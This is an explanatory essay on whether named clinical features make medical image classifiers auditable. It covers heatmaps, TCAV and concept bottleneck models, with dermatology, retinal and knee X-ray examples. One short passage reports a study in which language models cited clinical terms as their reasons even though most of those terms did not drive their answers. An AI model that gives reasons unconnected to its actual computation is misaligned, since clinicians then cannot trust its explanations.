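# Whether clinician-named features give auditable explanations of medical AI models

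## What is a clinician-named feature, and what would count as checking one?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole, and returns a score for one or more diagnoses. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train the network on thousands of images with known diagnoses, adjusting its internal weights until its scores fit those diagnoses. They don't specify which visual signs the network should use, and it doesn't output a reason for its score.

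Developers measure how good the scores are by comparing them with labels they treat as true, called the reference standard. These labels can be biopsy results, the majority vote of a panel of doctors, or phrases from old reports. The most common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means one no better than chance.

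Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. The networks reached average AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837 across 14 findings at that hospital. The results also show why the reference standard matters. The NIH labels came from radiology reports, while the labels for X-rays from two Hanoi hospitals were the consensus of five radiologists. On the ten findings the team could compare, the AUC of one network rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, which fits with the cleaner labels there. AUC also measures only how well a network ranks X-rays. At Stanford, the same network still ranked X-rays for edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUC above 0.82, but it detected fewer than 1% of the cases at the cut-off the team had tuned on NIH images.

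A good AUC does not guarantee that a model predicts for a good reason either. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that rely on the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, and the drain is missing in the undiagnosed patients who need the classifier.

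### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual remedy is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions of the image that most influenced the output. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, traces backwards from the predicted diagnosis to the network's last image-processing layer and estimates which regions contributed most. Heatmaps are easy to produce because they work on a network after training, need no expert annotation, and are included in standard software (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*). Among 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* counted 17 with image-based explanations and only eight with text in dermatologists' own concepts.

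A heatmap can expose a gross error, for instance when it highlights a label in the corner of an X-ray instead of the lung. When it highlights a sensible place, it is harder to interpret, because it shows where the evidence is but not how the network used it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows one photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two heatmaps look essentially the same.

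Chanda and colleagues apply this to skin lesions. If a heatmap for a melanoma output highlights the lower left of a lesion, a dermatologist may look there, find a suspicious structure, and assume the output was based on it. They can't know that, because the same patch may also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, and even if it contains neither, the network may have responded to something else. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap, and they worry that doctors fill it by assuming the network used whatever they expected to see.

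The maps themselves may also be unreliable. Durak and colleagues report that several popular methods drew similar heatmaps even after researchers scrambled the network's learned weights, so those maps mostly traced edges and textures in the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, warns that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing.

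The Grad-CAM maps of Chapagai and colleagues passed the scrambling test but located findings less accurately than radiologists did. On 520 findings from Stanford X-rays, the hottest point of the better network's map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time, against 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point. The team then tested whether heatmaps could help detect wrong outputs. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this number to an error detector that already used the network's confidence. The detector's AUC never rose by more than 0.011. A finer measure might do better, since a map can concentrate on the chest and still miss the finding, but this result is weak evidence for heatmaps as a safeguard.

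### Explaining by named features

A clinician-named feature is a visible finding that has an established clinical name and that developers use as a unit of explanation. The technical literature calls it a concept. Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022) favour such explanations in *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* because they match what physicians already know.

A hypothetical patient has a dark, uneven spot on her back. A dermatologist photographs it using dermoscopy, which makes structures just under the skin's surface visible. A classifier analyzes the photograph and returns "atypical pigment network present, blue-white veil absent, melanoma likely".

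A pigment network is a grid of brown or brown-black lines over a lighter brown background. *Dermoscopic Criteria, Histopathological Correlates and Genetic Findings of Thin Melanoma* (Massone, Hofman-Wellenhof and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical network of a harmless mole as even in colour and thickness, with lines that are thinner than the holes between them and fade gradually at the edge. In an atypical network, the lines vary in colour and thickness, are often thicker than the holes, spread asymmetrically, and may stop abruptly. An atypical network suggests melanoma, although it occasionally appears in a Spitz nevus, a benign kind of mole.

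A blue-white veil is a structureless blue patch under a whitish haze like ground glass. It usually lies over a raised part of the lesion, and the blue comes from heavily pigmented cells below a thickened outer layer of skin. It too is associated with melanoma but does not prove it. PCDS's *Blue-white veil* lists several other growths that can have one, including Spitz nevi and seborrheic keratoses (common benign warty growths).

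Some methods test a finished model for a named feature. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), for example, measures how sensitive the model's output is to that feature. Others build the model around the named features. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts the features and then computes the diagnosis from those predictions.

### Three checks on one lesion

Part of the output about the patient's spot concerns only the photograph. The presence check is to determine whether the photograph shows an atypical network and no veil. This requires the photograph and a competent reader, meaning a clinician who examines an image and records features or a diagnosis, but it doesn't require the model.

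The use check tests whether the model's "melanoma likely" output depends on the atypical network itself or on something that accompanies it. Suppose the dermatologists who took the training photographs tended to lay a ruler beside lesions that worried them. Many of those lesions had atypical networks, so training could produce a model whose network score and melanoma score both rise whenever a ruler is in view. If the patient's photograph includes a ruler and her lesion has an atypical network, a dermatologist who compares the explanation with the photograph will find nothing wrong. The explanation passes the presence check but fails the use check, and detecting the failure requires an experiment on the model, such as cropping out the ruler and running the model again.

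Failures of this kind occur, at least in a neighbouring field. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested language models that answer clinical questions in text and cite clinical terms as their reasons. Only 19.2% of the symptom terms drove the answer. Anatomical terms had the highest rate, at 31.8%. Those models write their explanations freely, so the figures don't transfer to an image classifier with a fixed list of features, but they show that a relevant medical term can appear in an explanation without affecting the answer.

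For an image classifier, the use check covers two links, from image to feature score and from feature score to diagnosis, and researchers often test only one. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tests the first by masking the part of the image that should show a feature and measuring whether the response for that feature changes. The results depended heavily on the feature. *CoPA* (2025), which presents a model for skin lesions, tests the second by overwriting the model's feature predictions by hand. Making one prediction wrong lowered diagnostic accuracy by 2.4%, and making two wrong lowered it by 3.2%; corrections raised it by 0.5% and 1.1%. *CoPA* takes this as proof that the model relies heavily on the features, which seems a strong conclusion to draw from small changes. Even a large change would not solve the ruler problem, because a score named "atypical network" can determine the diagnosis while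 the score itself depends on a ruler in the image.

An explanation can also pass the use check and fail the presence check. Tests on many images may show that the melanoma score rises and falls with the pigment network. But if one patient has fine dark hairs across a harmless mole, the hairs could raise the network score, and the output would report a network that isn't there. A dermatologist looking at the photograph would catch this error at once.

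The remaining check is sufficiency, meaning whether the named features account for the diagnosis without any unnamed information. *Cancer Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* describes a scoring rule that dermatologists use, the seven-point checklist. An atypical network, a blue-white veil and an atypical vascular pattern earn two points each, four minor features earn one point each, and a total of three or more means melanoma. The patient's lesion has an atypical network and no veil, which scores two points, so the checklist would not give melanoma on the reported features alone.

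The model doesn't have to follow the checklist and may simply give the pigment network more weight. But an outsider can look for a second lesion with the same two entries, network present and veil absent. If the model outputs "melanoma unlikely" for that lesion, something not on the list changed the result. It could be a genuine sign that the developers left out, such as irregular streaks at the edge, or an irrelevant detail, such as the ruler. Chanda and colleagues built a model that makes part of this check easy. It infers melanoma whenever it detects at least two melanoma characteristics from a published list, so anyone can redo the count. But the count covers only the last step, and each detection could still depend on information other than the characteristic it is named after.

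A model that fails the sufficiency check may still diagnose correctly. Massone and colleagues note that experts can miss melanomas that show no features or look like benign lesions. A classifier that caught one of these from a pattern nobody has named would be useful, but its list of named features would not explain how it reached the diagnosis.

### What a biopsy can settle

If the dermatologist doubts "melanoma likely", she can cut the lesion out and send it to a pathologist. Massone and colleagues call examination under the microscope the gold standard for pigmented lesions, but they also describe a gray zone for which pathologists have coined labels such as "melanocytic tumors of uncertain malignant potential". For most lesions, though, the diagnosis under the microscope doesn't depend on how the photograph looked to anyone, so a biopsy could show that a lesion isn't melanoma even if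 every dermatologist in the clinic said it was.

"Atypical pigment network present" has no such independent check. The network corresponds to long, heavily pigmented ridges on the underside of the outer skin layer. But what makes a network atypical is how its lines look from above, which is the view dermoscopy gives, while the pathologist looks at vertical slices. Software could measure the thickness of those lines, but the people who read the images would still have to decide how much variation counts as atypical.

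In practice, studies use the microscope result as the truth about the diagnosis and feature labels, which record clinicians' judgements, as the truth about the features. For *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, 106 dermatologists from 14 European countries marked a set of features as present or absent without knowing the microscope result. Chanda and colleagues got their feature labels from 14 dermatologists, who annotated 3,611 images. Elsewhere in medicine, some findings can be checked with a separate test. For example, a CT scan can confirm fluid around the lung that a radiologist suspects on an X-ray. But for most visual features, the reference standard is what readers say. A presence check therefore compares the model with people, and it can't be more reliable than the agreement between those people.

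### Auditable, understandable, persuasive, accurate

An explanation is auditable if someone other than its developer can test it with the presence, use and sufficiency checks and could find it to be wrong. A false explanation can therefore be auditable, as the one with the ruler behind it was, because an outsider could show that it was false.

Making an explanation understandable is much easier than making it auditable. Any dermatologist understands "atypical pigment network present" on first reading, before anyone has tested it. For this reason, *ConceptSMILE* argues for auditing each concept separately. The literature makes a related distinction between plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits clinical knowledge, and faithfulness or fidelity, which is how well it fits what the model computes. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) recommends measuring the two independently. Durak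 and colleagues are most concerned about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, because a doctor who inspects one can't tell it from a good explanation.

Such an explanation can still persuade. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the false impression left by an after-the-fact explanation "ersatz understanding." Showing people how a model works does not solve this problem by itself. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi cites an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors from a model that showed its weighting formula than from one that gave no explanation. People seem to have taken the formula's presence as a reason not to check it.

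Accuracy is also separate from these checks. The patient's lesion might have an atypical network, and the model might use that feature properly and use nothing else, but the diagnosis would still be wrong if the biopsy showed a Spitz nevus. The pneumothorax classifiers that relied on chest drains are the opposite case, since they were often right on the test set for a reason no doctor would accept.

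Researchers have seldom measured any of this formally. Durak and colleagues cite a review of radiology studies from January 2016 to January 2021 that found 179 studies with some form of explanation, one of which used a formal measure of the explanation's quality. Practice may have improved since then. The checks also require different kinds of access. A hospital that sees only the photograph and the printed line "atypical pigment network present" can do a presence check. To test use, it must be able to run the model on altered images, and to test sufficiency, it needs the feature values and outputs for many lesions. If the vendor provides neither, an outsider can check the dermatology in the explanation but must rely on the vendor's claims about use and sufficiency.

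## Can a trained model be tested for its use of a clinical feature?

Many classifiers are trained only on images and diagnoses, so they have no output for "atypical pigment network" that an analyst could compare with a photograph. To test whether such a model uses the feature, the analyst must first find out whether the model represents it internally. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed TCAV for this purpose in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV requires no retraining, and the analyst can choose the feature after the model is trained because she defines it with a set of pictures.

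### From example images to a score

To test whether a melanoma classifier uses atypical pigment networks, an analyst collects photographs that show them and a comparison set that doesn't, often a random selection. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures per feature, but those features were everyday things such as arms.

She feeds both sets into the neural network and records the activations at one layer. These are a list of numbers for each photograph, so each photograph becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number. She then fits a linear classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the photographs with the feature. If the method works, moving a photograph's activations along v makes them more like those of a lesion with an atypical network.

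Next she takes a set of melanoma photographs and calculates, for each one, how the melanoma score would change if the activations moved a tiny step along v. Let f(x) be the activations for photograph x, and let h be the calculation by which the remaining layers turn activations into a melanoma score. The sensitivity is the directional derivative:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

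The gradient ∇h measures how strongly the score responds to each activation. Suppose a layer has two activations and v is (0.8, 0.6). A photograph with gradient (0.6, −0.2) has a sensitivity of 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, so more of the feature would raise its melanoma score. Another with gradient (0.1, −0.5) has a sensitivity of 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.22, so more of the feature would lower its score.

The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity:

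TCAV = (melanoma photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all melanoma photographs)

If 150 of 200 melanoma photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.75. A score near 0.5 means the feature has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means it usually counts against melanoma. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so 0.75 doesn't mean that the feature supplies three quarters of the evidence. A feature that raises the model's melanoma output only slightly in every photograph still scores 1.

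Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random comparison images each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 and discard features that fail.

The TCAV paper also reports a test in which the right answer was roughly known. The researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Then they removed the captions. A network that still did well must have been using the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while reliance on the picture varied between networks for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. When 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they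 were right 52% of the time, close to chance. This is good evidence for TCAV, but a caption is much easier to distinguish from a cucumber than an atypical pigment network is from a typical one.

### Two tests on retinal photographs

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (the most severe). The features they tested included microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for features that doctors associate with that level and low for one that they don't.

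At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a finding the paper abbreviates as HMA, which is more typical of level 2. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1. This is the kind of discovery an audit should make, but the team did not test whether making the model less sensitive to HMA would remove the error, so the link is plausible but unproven. A high score for an approved feature isn't always reassuring. A laser scar shows that someone has already treated the eye, so a model that relies on it could have the same problem as the pneumothorax classifiers that relied on chest drains.

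*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Storås and Sundgaard, 2024) compares TCAV with concept bottleneck models on six findings: microaneurysms, hemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates, abnormal small vessels within the retina (IRMA), and newly grown vessels (neovascularization). For each finding, Storås and Sundgaard used 45 images that showed it and 20 different sets of 45 images that did not, and balanced the other findings between the two groups.

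The model explained with TCAV could be trained on more than 33,800 photographs because it needed only severity grades. The bottleneck model also needed labels for six features, and the only collection with all six was FGADR, which has 1,842 photographs. The table gives accuracy and balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy at each severity level so that the many healthy eyes don't dominate the result.

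| Model | Accuracy, all sources | Balanced accuracy, all sources | Accuracy, FGADR | Balanced accuracy, FGADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, explained with TCAV | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Bottleneck, four features | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
| Bottleneck, six features | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

The six-feature model did very badly on photographs from other sources, but its balanced accuracy on FGADR was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. Much of the gap on photographs from other sources probably comes from the amount and variety of training data, which is still a practical reason to use TCAV where feature labels are scarce.

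Unlike TCAV, the bottleneck model allows intervention, which means correcting a wrong feature prediction and recomputing the grade. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected wrong features throughout the FGADR test set, balanced accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.0%, but plain accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%. Balanced accuracy reached 69.4% when they corrected features only in images the model had misgraded. A clinic couldn't reproduce that result because it would have to know beforehand which grades were wrong.

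The TCAV rankings mostly agreed with the grading guidelines. Microaneurysms ranked first at level 1, where they should be the only finding, and new vessels ranked first at level 4, the only level where they occur. At level 2, however, IRMA ranked first, although it belongs mainly to level 3. Storås and Sundgaard found that several level 2 images did contain IRMA and concluded that the ranking was reasonable. Kim and colleagues had treated a similar mismatch as a sign of model error. Either interpretation may be right, but the guidelines can't be used to decide between them. Agreement with the guidelines makes a ranking plausible but doesn't establish what the model computes.

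### Features that come in degrees

TCAV sorts its example images into those with the feature and those without it. The book chapter *Deep Learning Interpretability* points out that clinicians more often describe findings by a measurement or a grade, such as the size of a lesion. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) therefore replaces the linear classifier with a linear regression. Each example image comes with a measurement c, such as the average area of its cell nuclei, and the regression finds the vector v for which v · f(x) comes closest to c across the images. This regression concept vector points towards larger nuclei, and the analyst computes sensitivity along it as before.

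They also replaced the count of positive images with a score that takes size into account:

Br = R² × (μ / σ)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression captures, while μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. With R² = 0.8, μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.15, Br is 1.6. If the regression fits poorly, with R² = 0.1, Br falls to 0.2 for the same sensitivities. The last step divides every feature's score by the largest absolute score, so scores run from −1 to 1.

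Graziani and colleagues tested a network that separates tumor from non-tumor tissue in breast cancer patients' lymph nodes with 92.4% accuracy. They measured the size, shape and texture of nuclei in 300 patches of breast tissue. Texture contrast pushed the output towards tumor, with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Texture correlation pushed it strongly the other way, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The researchers link these results to abnormally dark nuclei, a sign in the standard grading system. Measurement made the feature more precise, but texture correlation is an image-processing statistic that a pathologist wouldn't put in a report.

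The regression for the Euler coefficient, a shape measure, was so unstable between reruns that the team suspected its vectors were just random directions. The coefficient still passed TCAV's significance test, with a p-value of 0.01. Its Br score, which penalizes a bad fit, was close to zero, with a p-value of 1.0.

### How much depends on the analyst's choices

The analyst chooses the example images, the random comparison images and the layer, and each choice can change the result even though the model stays the same.

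Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how the choice of example images affects feature vectors in a network that recognizes scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. For each of 32 everyday features, they built one vector from each of two public image collections and compared the pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was about 0.08. Yet within their own collections, the vectors separated images with the feature from images without it well, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. A high AUC, the usual measure of a vector's quality, therefore doesn't show that different example images would give a similar vector.

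Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors rather than final TCAV scores. Two quite different vectors can still produce similar scores, so the explanations might not have changed as much. They suspect that the collections were too different. Dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. They recommend choosing example images that resemble the model's training data. But medical analysts rarely have much choice of images. Storås and Sundgaard needed 45 images with new vessels, and the only collection that labelled them had 49. People reading the photographs may also disagree about which ones show the feature.

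Even the position of a feature in the example images can affect what the resulting vector represents. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) used example images with stripes only on the left and got a vector for "stripes on the left" rather than for stripes in general.

The random comparison images also add noise. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the vector falls in inverse proportion to the number of random images. In experiments with images, text and tables, the variance of the vectors fell as predicted, but the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling.

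Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to the way TCAV counts signs. If a photograph's sensitivity is almost zero, a slight tilt of the vector can flip its sign. If 40 of 200 melanoma photographs are like this, the score can move by as much as 0.2, however many random images the analyst adds. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images into several modest sets and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. *α-TCAV* (2026) also attributes the problem to counting signs, but adds that averaging takes more computation and produces underconfident scores.

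Averaging doesn't help with the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of colored, textured shapes. The score for "cross" suggested that crosses counted in favor of a class when measured in one layer and against it when measured in another, though both layers represented shapes well, with vector accuracies above 93%. Contradictions this complete were uncommon. Across all features and classes, the layers split evenly in 5.5% of cases for the artificial images and 2.1% for ordinary photographs, and they disagreed substantially in 23% and 14%. An analyst who reports only one layer may therefore be reporting one that happens to support her view. Nicolson and colleagues think that different layers represent different parts of a feature, so they advise testing several.

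### When features occur together

A network can encode a feature without using it. In principle, TCAV can distinguish encoding from use, because its score depends on the gradient, and an unused feature should have no consistent effect. But *ICON decomposition* (2026) objects that a feature's score also includes the contribution of anything correlated with it.

Nicolson and colleagues showed how this happens. They made a version of their artificial images in which only triangles were red, and trained a network to recognize striped triangles. Color was irrelevant to the task, and the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The TCAV score for red was still high because red shapes were always triangles, so the vector for red pointed partly towards triangles.

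The ruler beside the patient's mole could cause the same problem. If many of the photographs with an atypical network also contain a ruler, the analyst's vector will point partly towards rulers, and a model that responds only to rulers could get a high score for atypical networks. Repeating the test 500 times with new random images allows a significance test to rule out chance, but not the effect of the rulers, because they are in the example images every time. With so many runs, the significance test also becomes very easy to pass. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is about 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5 even though the difference is too small to matter in practice.

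Choosing better example images is a more promising solution. The analyst can balance the other findings between the two sets, as Storås and Sundgaard did. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the images from one diagnosis when the target is a confounder. For example, to get a vector for rulers, the analyst would compare melanoma images that contain a ruler with melanoma images that don't, so that the vector doesn't also pick up signs of melanoma. Both methods work only for accompanying features that someone has thought of and labelled.

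### A melanoma model under test

Nicolson and colleagues also ran TCAV on a real dermoscopy task. Their melanoma classifier had an AUC of 0.91. They built vectors for named features, such as irregular streaks, using 70 images per feature from a collection with expert labels. They labelled rulers, dark corners and dark borders themselves as possible confounders.

With random comparison images, the vectors for the clinical features were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the team instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. The vectors for confounders reached 80–90%, so a ruler seems much easier to find in the network's activations than a clinical sign. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found something similar with everyday scenes, where "bathroom" was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower" or any other feature in its explanation.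 If a model recognizes the diagnosis better than the feature, it's hard to be confident that it used the feature to reach the diagnosis.

The TCAV scores still looked excellent. Irregular and atypical features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would hope. Many of the scores agreed across layers, and the scores changed little when the team used different comparison images. An analyst who relied only on these scores could have reported that the model works like a dermatologist.

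Regular and irregular vascular structures have opposite implications, so their vectors should point in different directions. But when the team compared the vectors made with the better comparison images, the one for regular structures was more similar to the one for irregular structures than to any other. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both vectors share the same comparison images. That makes sense, since anything that distinguishes vessels of either kind from no vessels would appear in both. The team concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful scores.

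The experiment used one model and a modest number of images, and Nicolson and colleagues still think TCAV is worth using if analysts check the vectors first. Relative TCAV, a variant Kim and colleagues had already suggested, might help because it compares two related features directly. Comparing atypical networks with typical ones would be a fairer test than comparing them with no network. But the experiment shows that high, significant and medically sensible scores can come from vectors that don't represent the features they are named after. It also didn't establish whether the model used rulers. They appeared to raise the melanoma score in one layer and lower it in another, and the vectors from the two layers were about equally accurate.

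### Which of the three checks can TCAV perform?

TCAV can't check whether a feature is present in an image. Sensitivity measures how the score would change if there were more of a feature, so it can be positive for a mole with no pigment network. The linear classifier used to derive the vector could guess whether the patient's photograph shows an atypical network, but at 60–75% accuracy it would be a poor substitute for a dermatologist looking at the photograph.

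The method can partly test whether a model uses a feature for a diagnosis as a whole. A score of 0.75 that holds up across layers, example images and repeated runs is evidence that the model's melanoma output depends on something close to the named feature. This evidence is weaker than an experiment on the photograph, because the analyst changes the activations and not the image. The score also doesn't show whether the patient's lesion belongs with the 150 photographs that had a positive response or the 50 that didn't. Her dermatologist could ask for the sensitivity of that one photograph, and newer variants produce explanations for single images, but if the vector points partly towards rulers, those explanations will partly reflect rulers too.

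TCAV can't perform the sufficiency check either. Each feature gets its own score, and the scores don't add up to the diagnosis. A model could score high on every item of the seven-point checklist even if much of its output depended on something nobody tested. An analyst can use TCAV to test for rulers only if she already suspects them.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes explanations by named features as "directly auditable by clinicians". This is true of TCAV's example images, which any dermatologist can check for stray rulers and wrong labels, but checking the concept activation vector requires access to the model's activations and gradients.

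## Does routing a diagnosis through named features make it checkable?

Researchers use TCAV to look for a clinical feature in a model that wasn't trained to represent it. Developers train a concept bottleneck model to score the named features before it makes a diagnosis, so they don't have to search for them afterward. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design after ordinary neural networks had become more accurate than earlier versions.

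The design makes a presence check easy, because an auditor can compare the score for "atypical pigment network" with the patient's photograph. It also gives some assurance of sufficiency, since the image can affect the diagnosis only through the named scores. Researchers soon found that this assurance is limited, because a score can carry more information than its name suggests.

### Two parts and three ways to train them

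The model computes f(g(x)), where x is the photograph. The image network g returns one number per named feature, and f turns those numbers into a diagnosis. f can be a small neural network or a weighted sum. Training requires images labeled with both a diagnosis and the named features, but the finished model takes only the image as input.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

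- In independent training, developers train g to match the feature labels and separately train f to get from the clinicians' labels to the diagnosis. During training, f never receives a score from g.
- In sequential training, they train g first and then train f on the scores that g produces, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- In joint training, they train both parts at once.

Joint training minimizes a combined loss:

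loss = Σ over images [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j) ]

L_Y penalizes a prediction that differs from the true diagnosis y, and L_C penalizes a score that differs from the label c_j for feature j. The weight λ sets how much the feature labels count. If λ is close to 0, the result is an ordinary neural network, and its scores need not match the features they are named after. If λ is very large, the result is close to sequential training. At values in between, training can make the score for atypical pigment networks slightly less accurate if that improves the melanoma predictions.

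### Correcting one score

Suppose a bottleneck model for skin lesions uses this formula for f:

log-odds of melanoma = −2 + 1.5 × network + 2 × veil

The patient's photograph gets a score of 0.9 for an atypical network and 0.1 for a blue-white veil. The log-odds of melanoma are therefore −2 + 1.35 + 0.2 = −0.45. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts this to a probability of 0.39.

Her dermatologist looks at the photograph and sees a small veil that the model missed. She changes the veil score to 1, an intervention that raises the log-odds to 1.35 and the probability to 0.79. She can also use the formula to calculate the probability without the network. With a network score of 0 and the original veil score, it would have been 0.14.

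An intervention changes the model's score for a veil, so it tests how the model responds to that score. As Koh and colleagues point out, it doesn't test whether a veil has the same effect in reality.

### The knee X-ray experiment

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects data on patients at risk of knee osteoarthritis. The task was to predict the disease's severity on a scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had labelled each X-ray for ten named features, including narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification.

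The root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted grade and the radiologists' grade, was 0.418 for sequential and joint training, 0.435 for independent training, and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Routing the grade through named features therefore did not reduce accuracy. The sequential model also matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. Its feature scores had an average error of 0.53, compared with 0.68 for those the team recovered from the ordinary network with linear classifiers similar to TCAV's.

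To simulate interventions, the researchers replaced predicted features with the radiologists' labels, always in the same order. Correcting two features per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its f had learned from radiologists' labels. But correcting the features of a joint model trained with a λ of 0.01 made its grades slightly worse, because its feature scores no longer meant the same thing as the labels.

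These results are good, but the task is favourable because radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade, so the features nearly define the right answer. The named features of melanoma don't define the diagnosis in that way. Corrections have also helped less on other tasks, with only small gains in *CoPA* and in the retinal study by Storås and Sundgaard.

Koh and colleagues also trained bottleneck models to recognize 200 bird species from 112 features, such as wing color. Here the bottleneck did reduce accuracy. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the photographs, compared with 19.9% for the jointly trained bottleneck model and 24.0% for the independently trained one.

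The design did have an advantage in a different test with birds, however. The researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network had an error rate of 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for both the joint and independent models. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a feature such as black wings, so the feature appears against many backgrounds and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Named features could also make a model less likely to rely on rulers in skin photographs, but only if dermatologists don't use rulers mainly for lesions with atypical pigment networks. The researchers don't expect every set of features to have this effect.

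### What else a score can carry

A dermatologist would take network scores of 0.6 and 0.9 to mean the same thing, that an atypical network is present. But with a veil score of 0.1, the formula gives a melanoma probability of 0.29 for the first and 0.39 for the second.

The difference is harmless if 0.9 means only that the network is easier to see. But suppose g has learned to output 0.9 when an atypical network has a ruler beside it and 0.6 when it doesn't. The score then carries information about the ruler to f, which is called leakage, even though both values count as correct for the named feature. If the dermatologist confirms the network by setting the score to 1, both lesions get a probability of 0.43 and the information about the ruler is lost. An accurate confirmation can therefore make the diagnosis less accurate if the model relied on leaked information.

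*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example with two features that cats and dogs share, fur and a tail. If g scores fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs, f can tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores, which should be useless for this.

*In Defense of Information Leakage* expresses leakage of this kind in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The 2026 paper, whose full title is *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, says that a score leaks information about the diagnosis when

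I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Ĉ is the model's score for a feature, C is the feature's true label, and Y is the diagnosis. The score leaks if it contains more information about the diagnosis than the true label does.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found evidence of this in the knee X-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten features and compared each with a predictor that received the radiologists' label for that feature and no image. A model that uses only the named feature shouldn't do much better than that predictor. The table gives the error in the predicted grade.

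| Source of the feature values | Best single feature | Worst single feature | All ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists' labels | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

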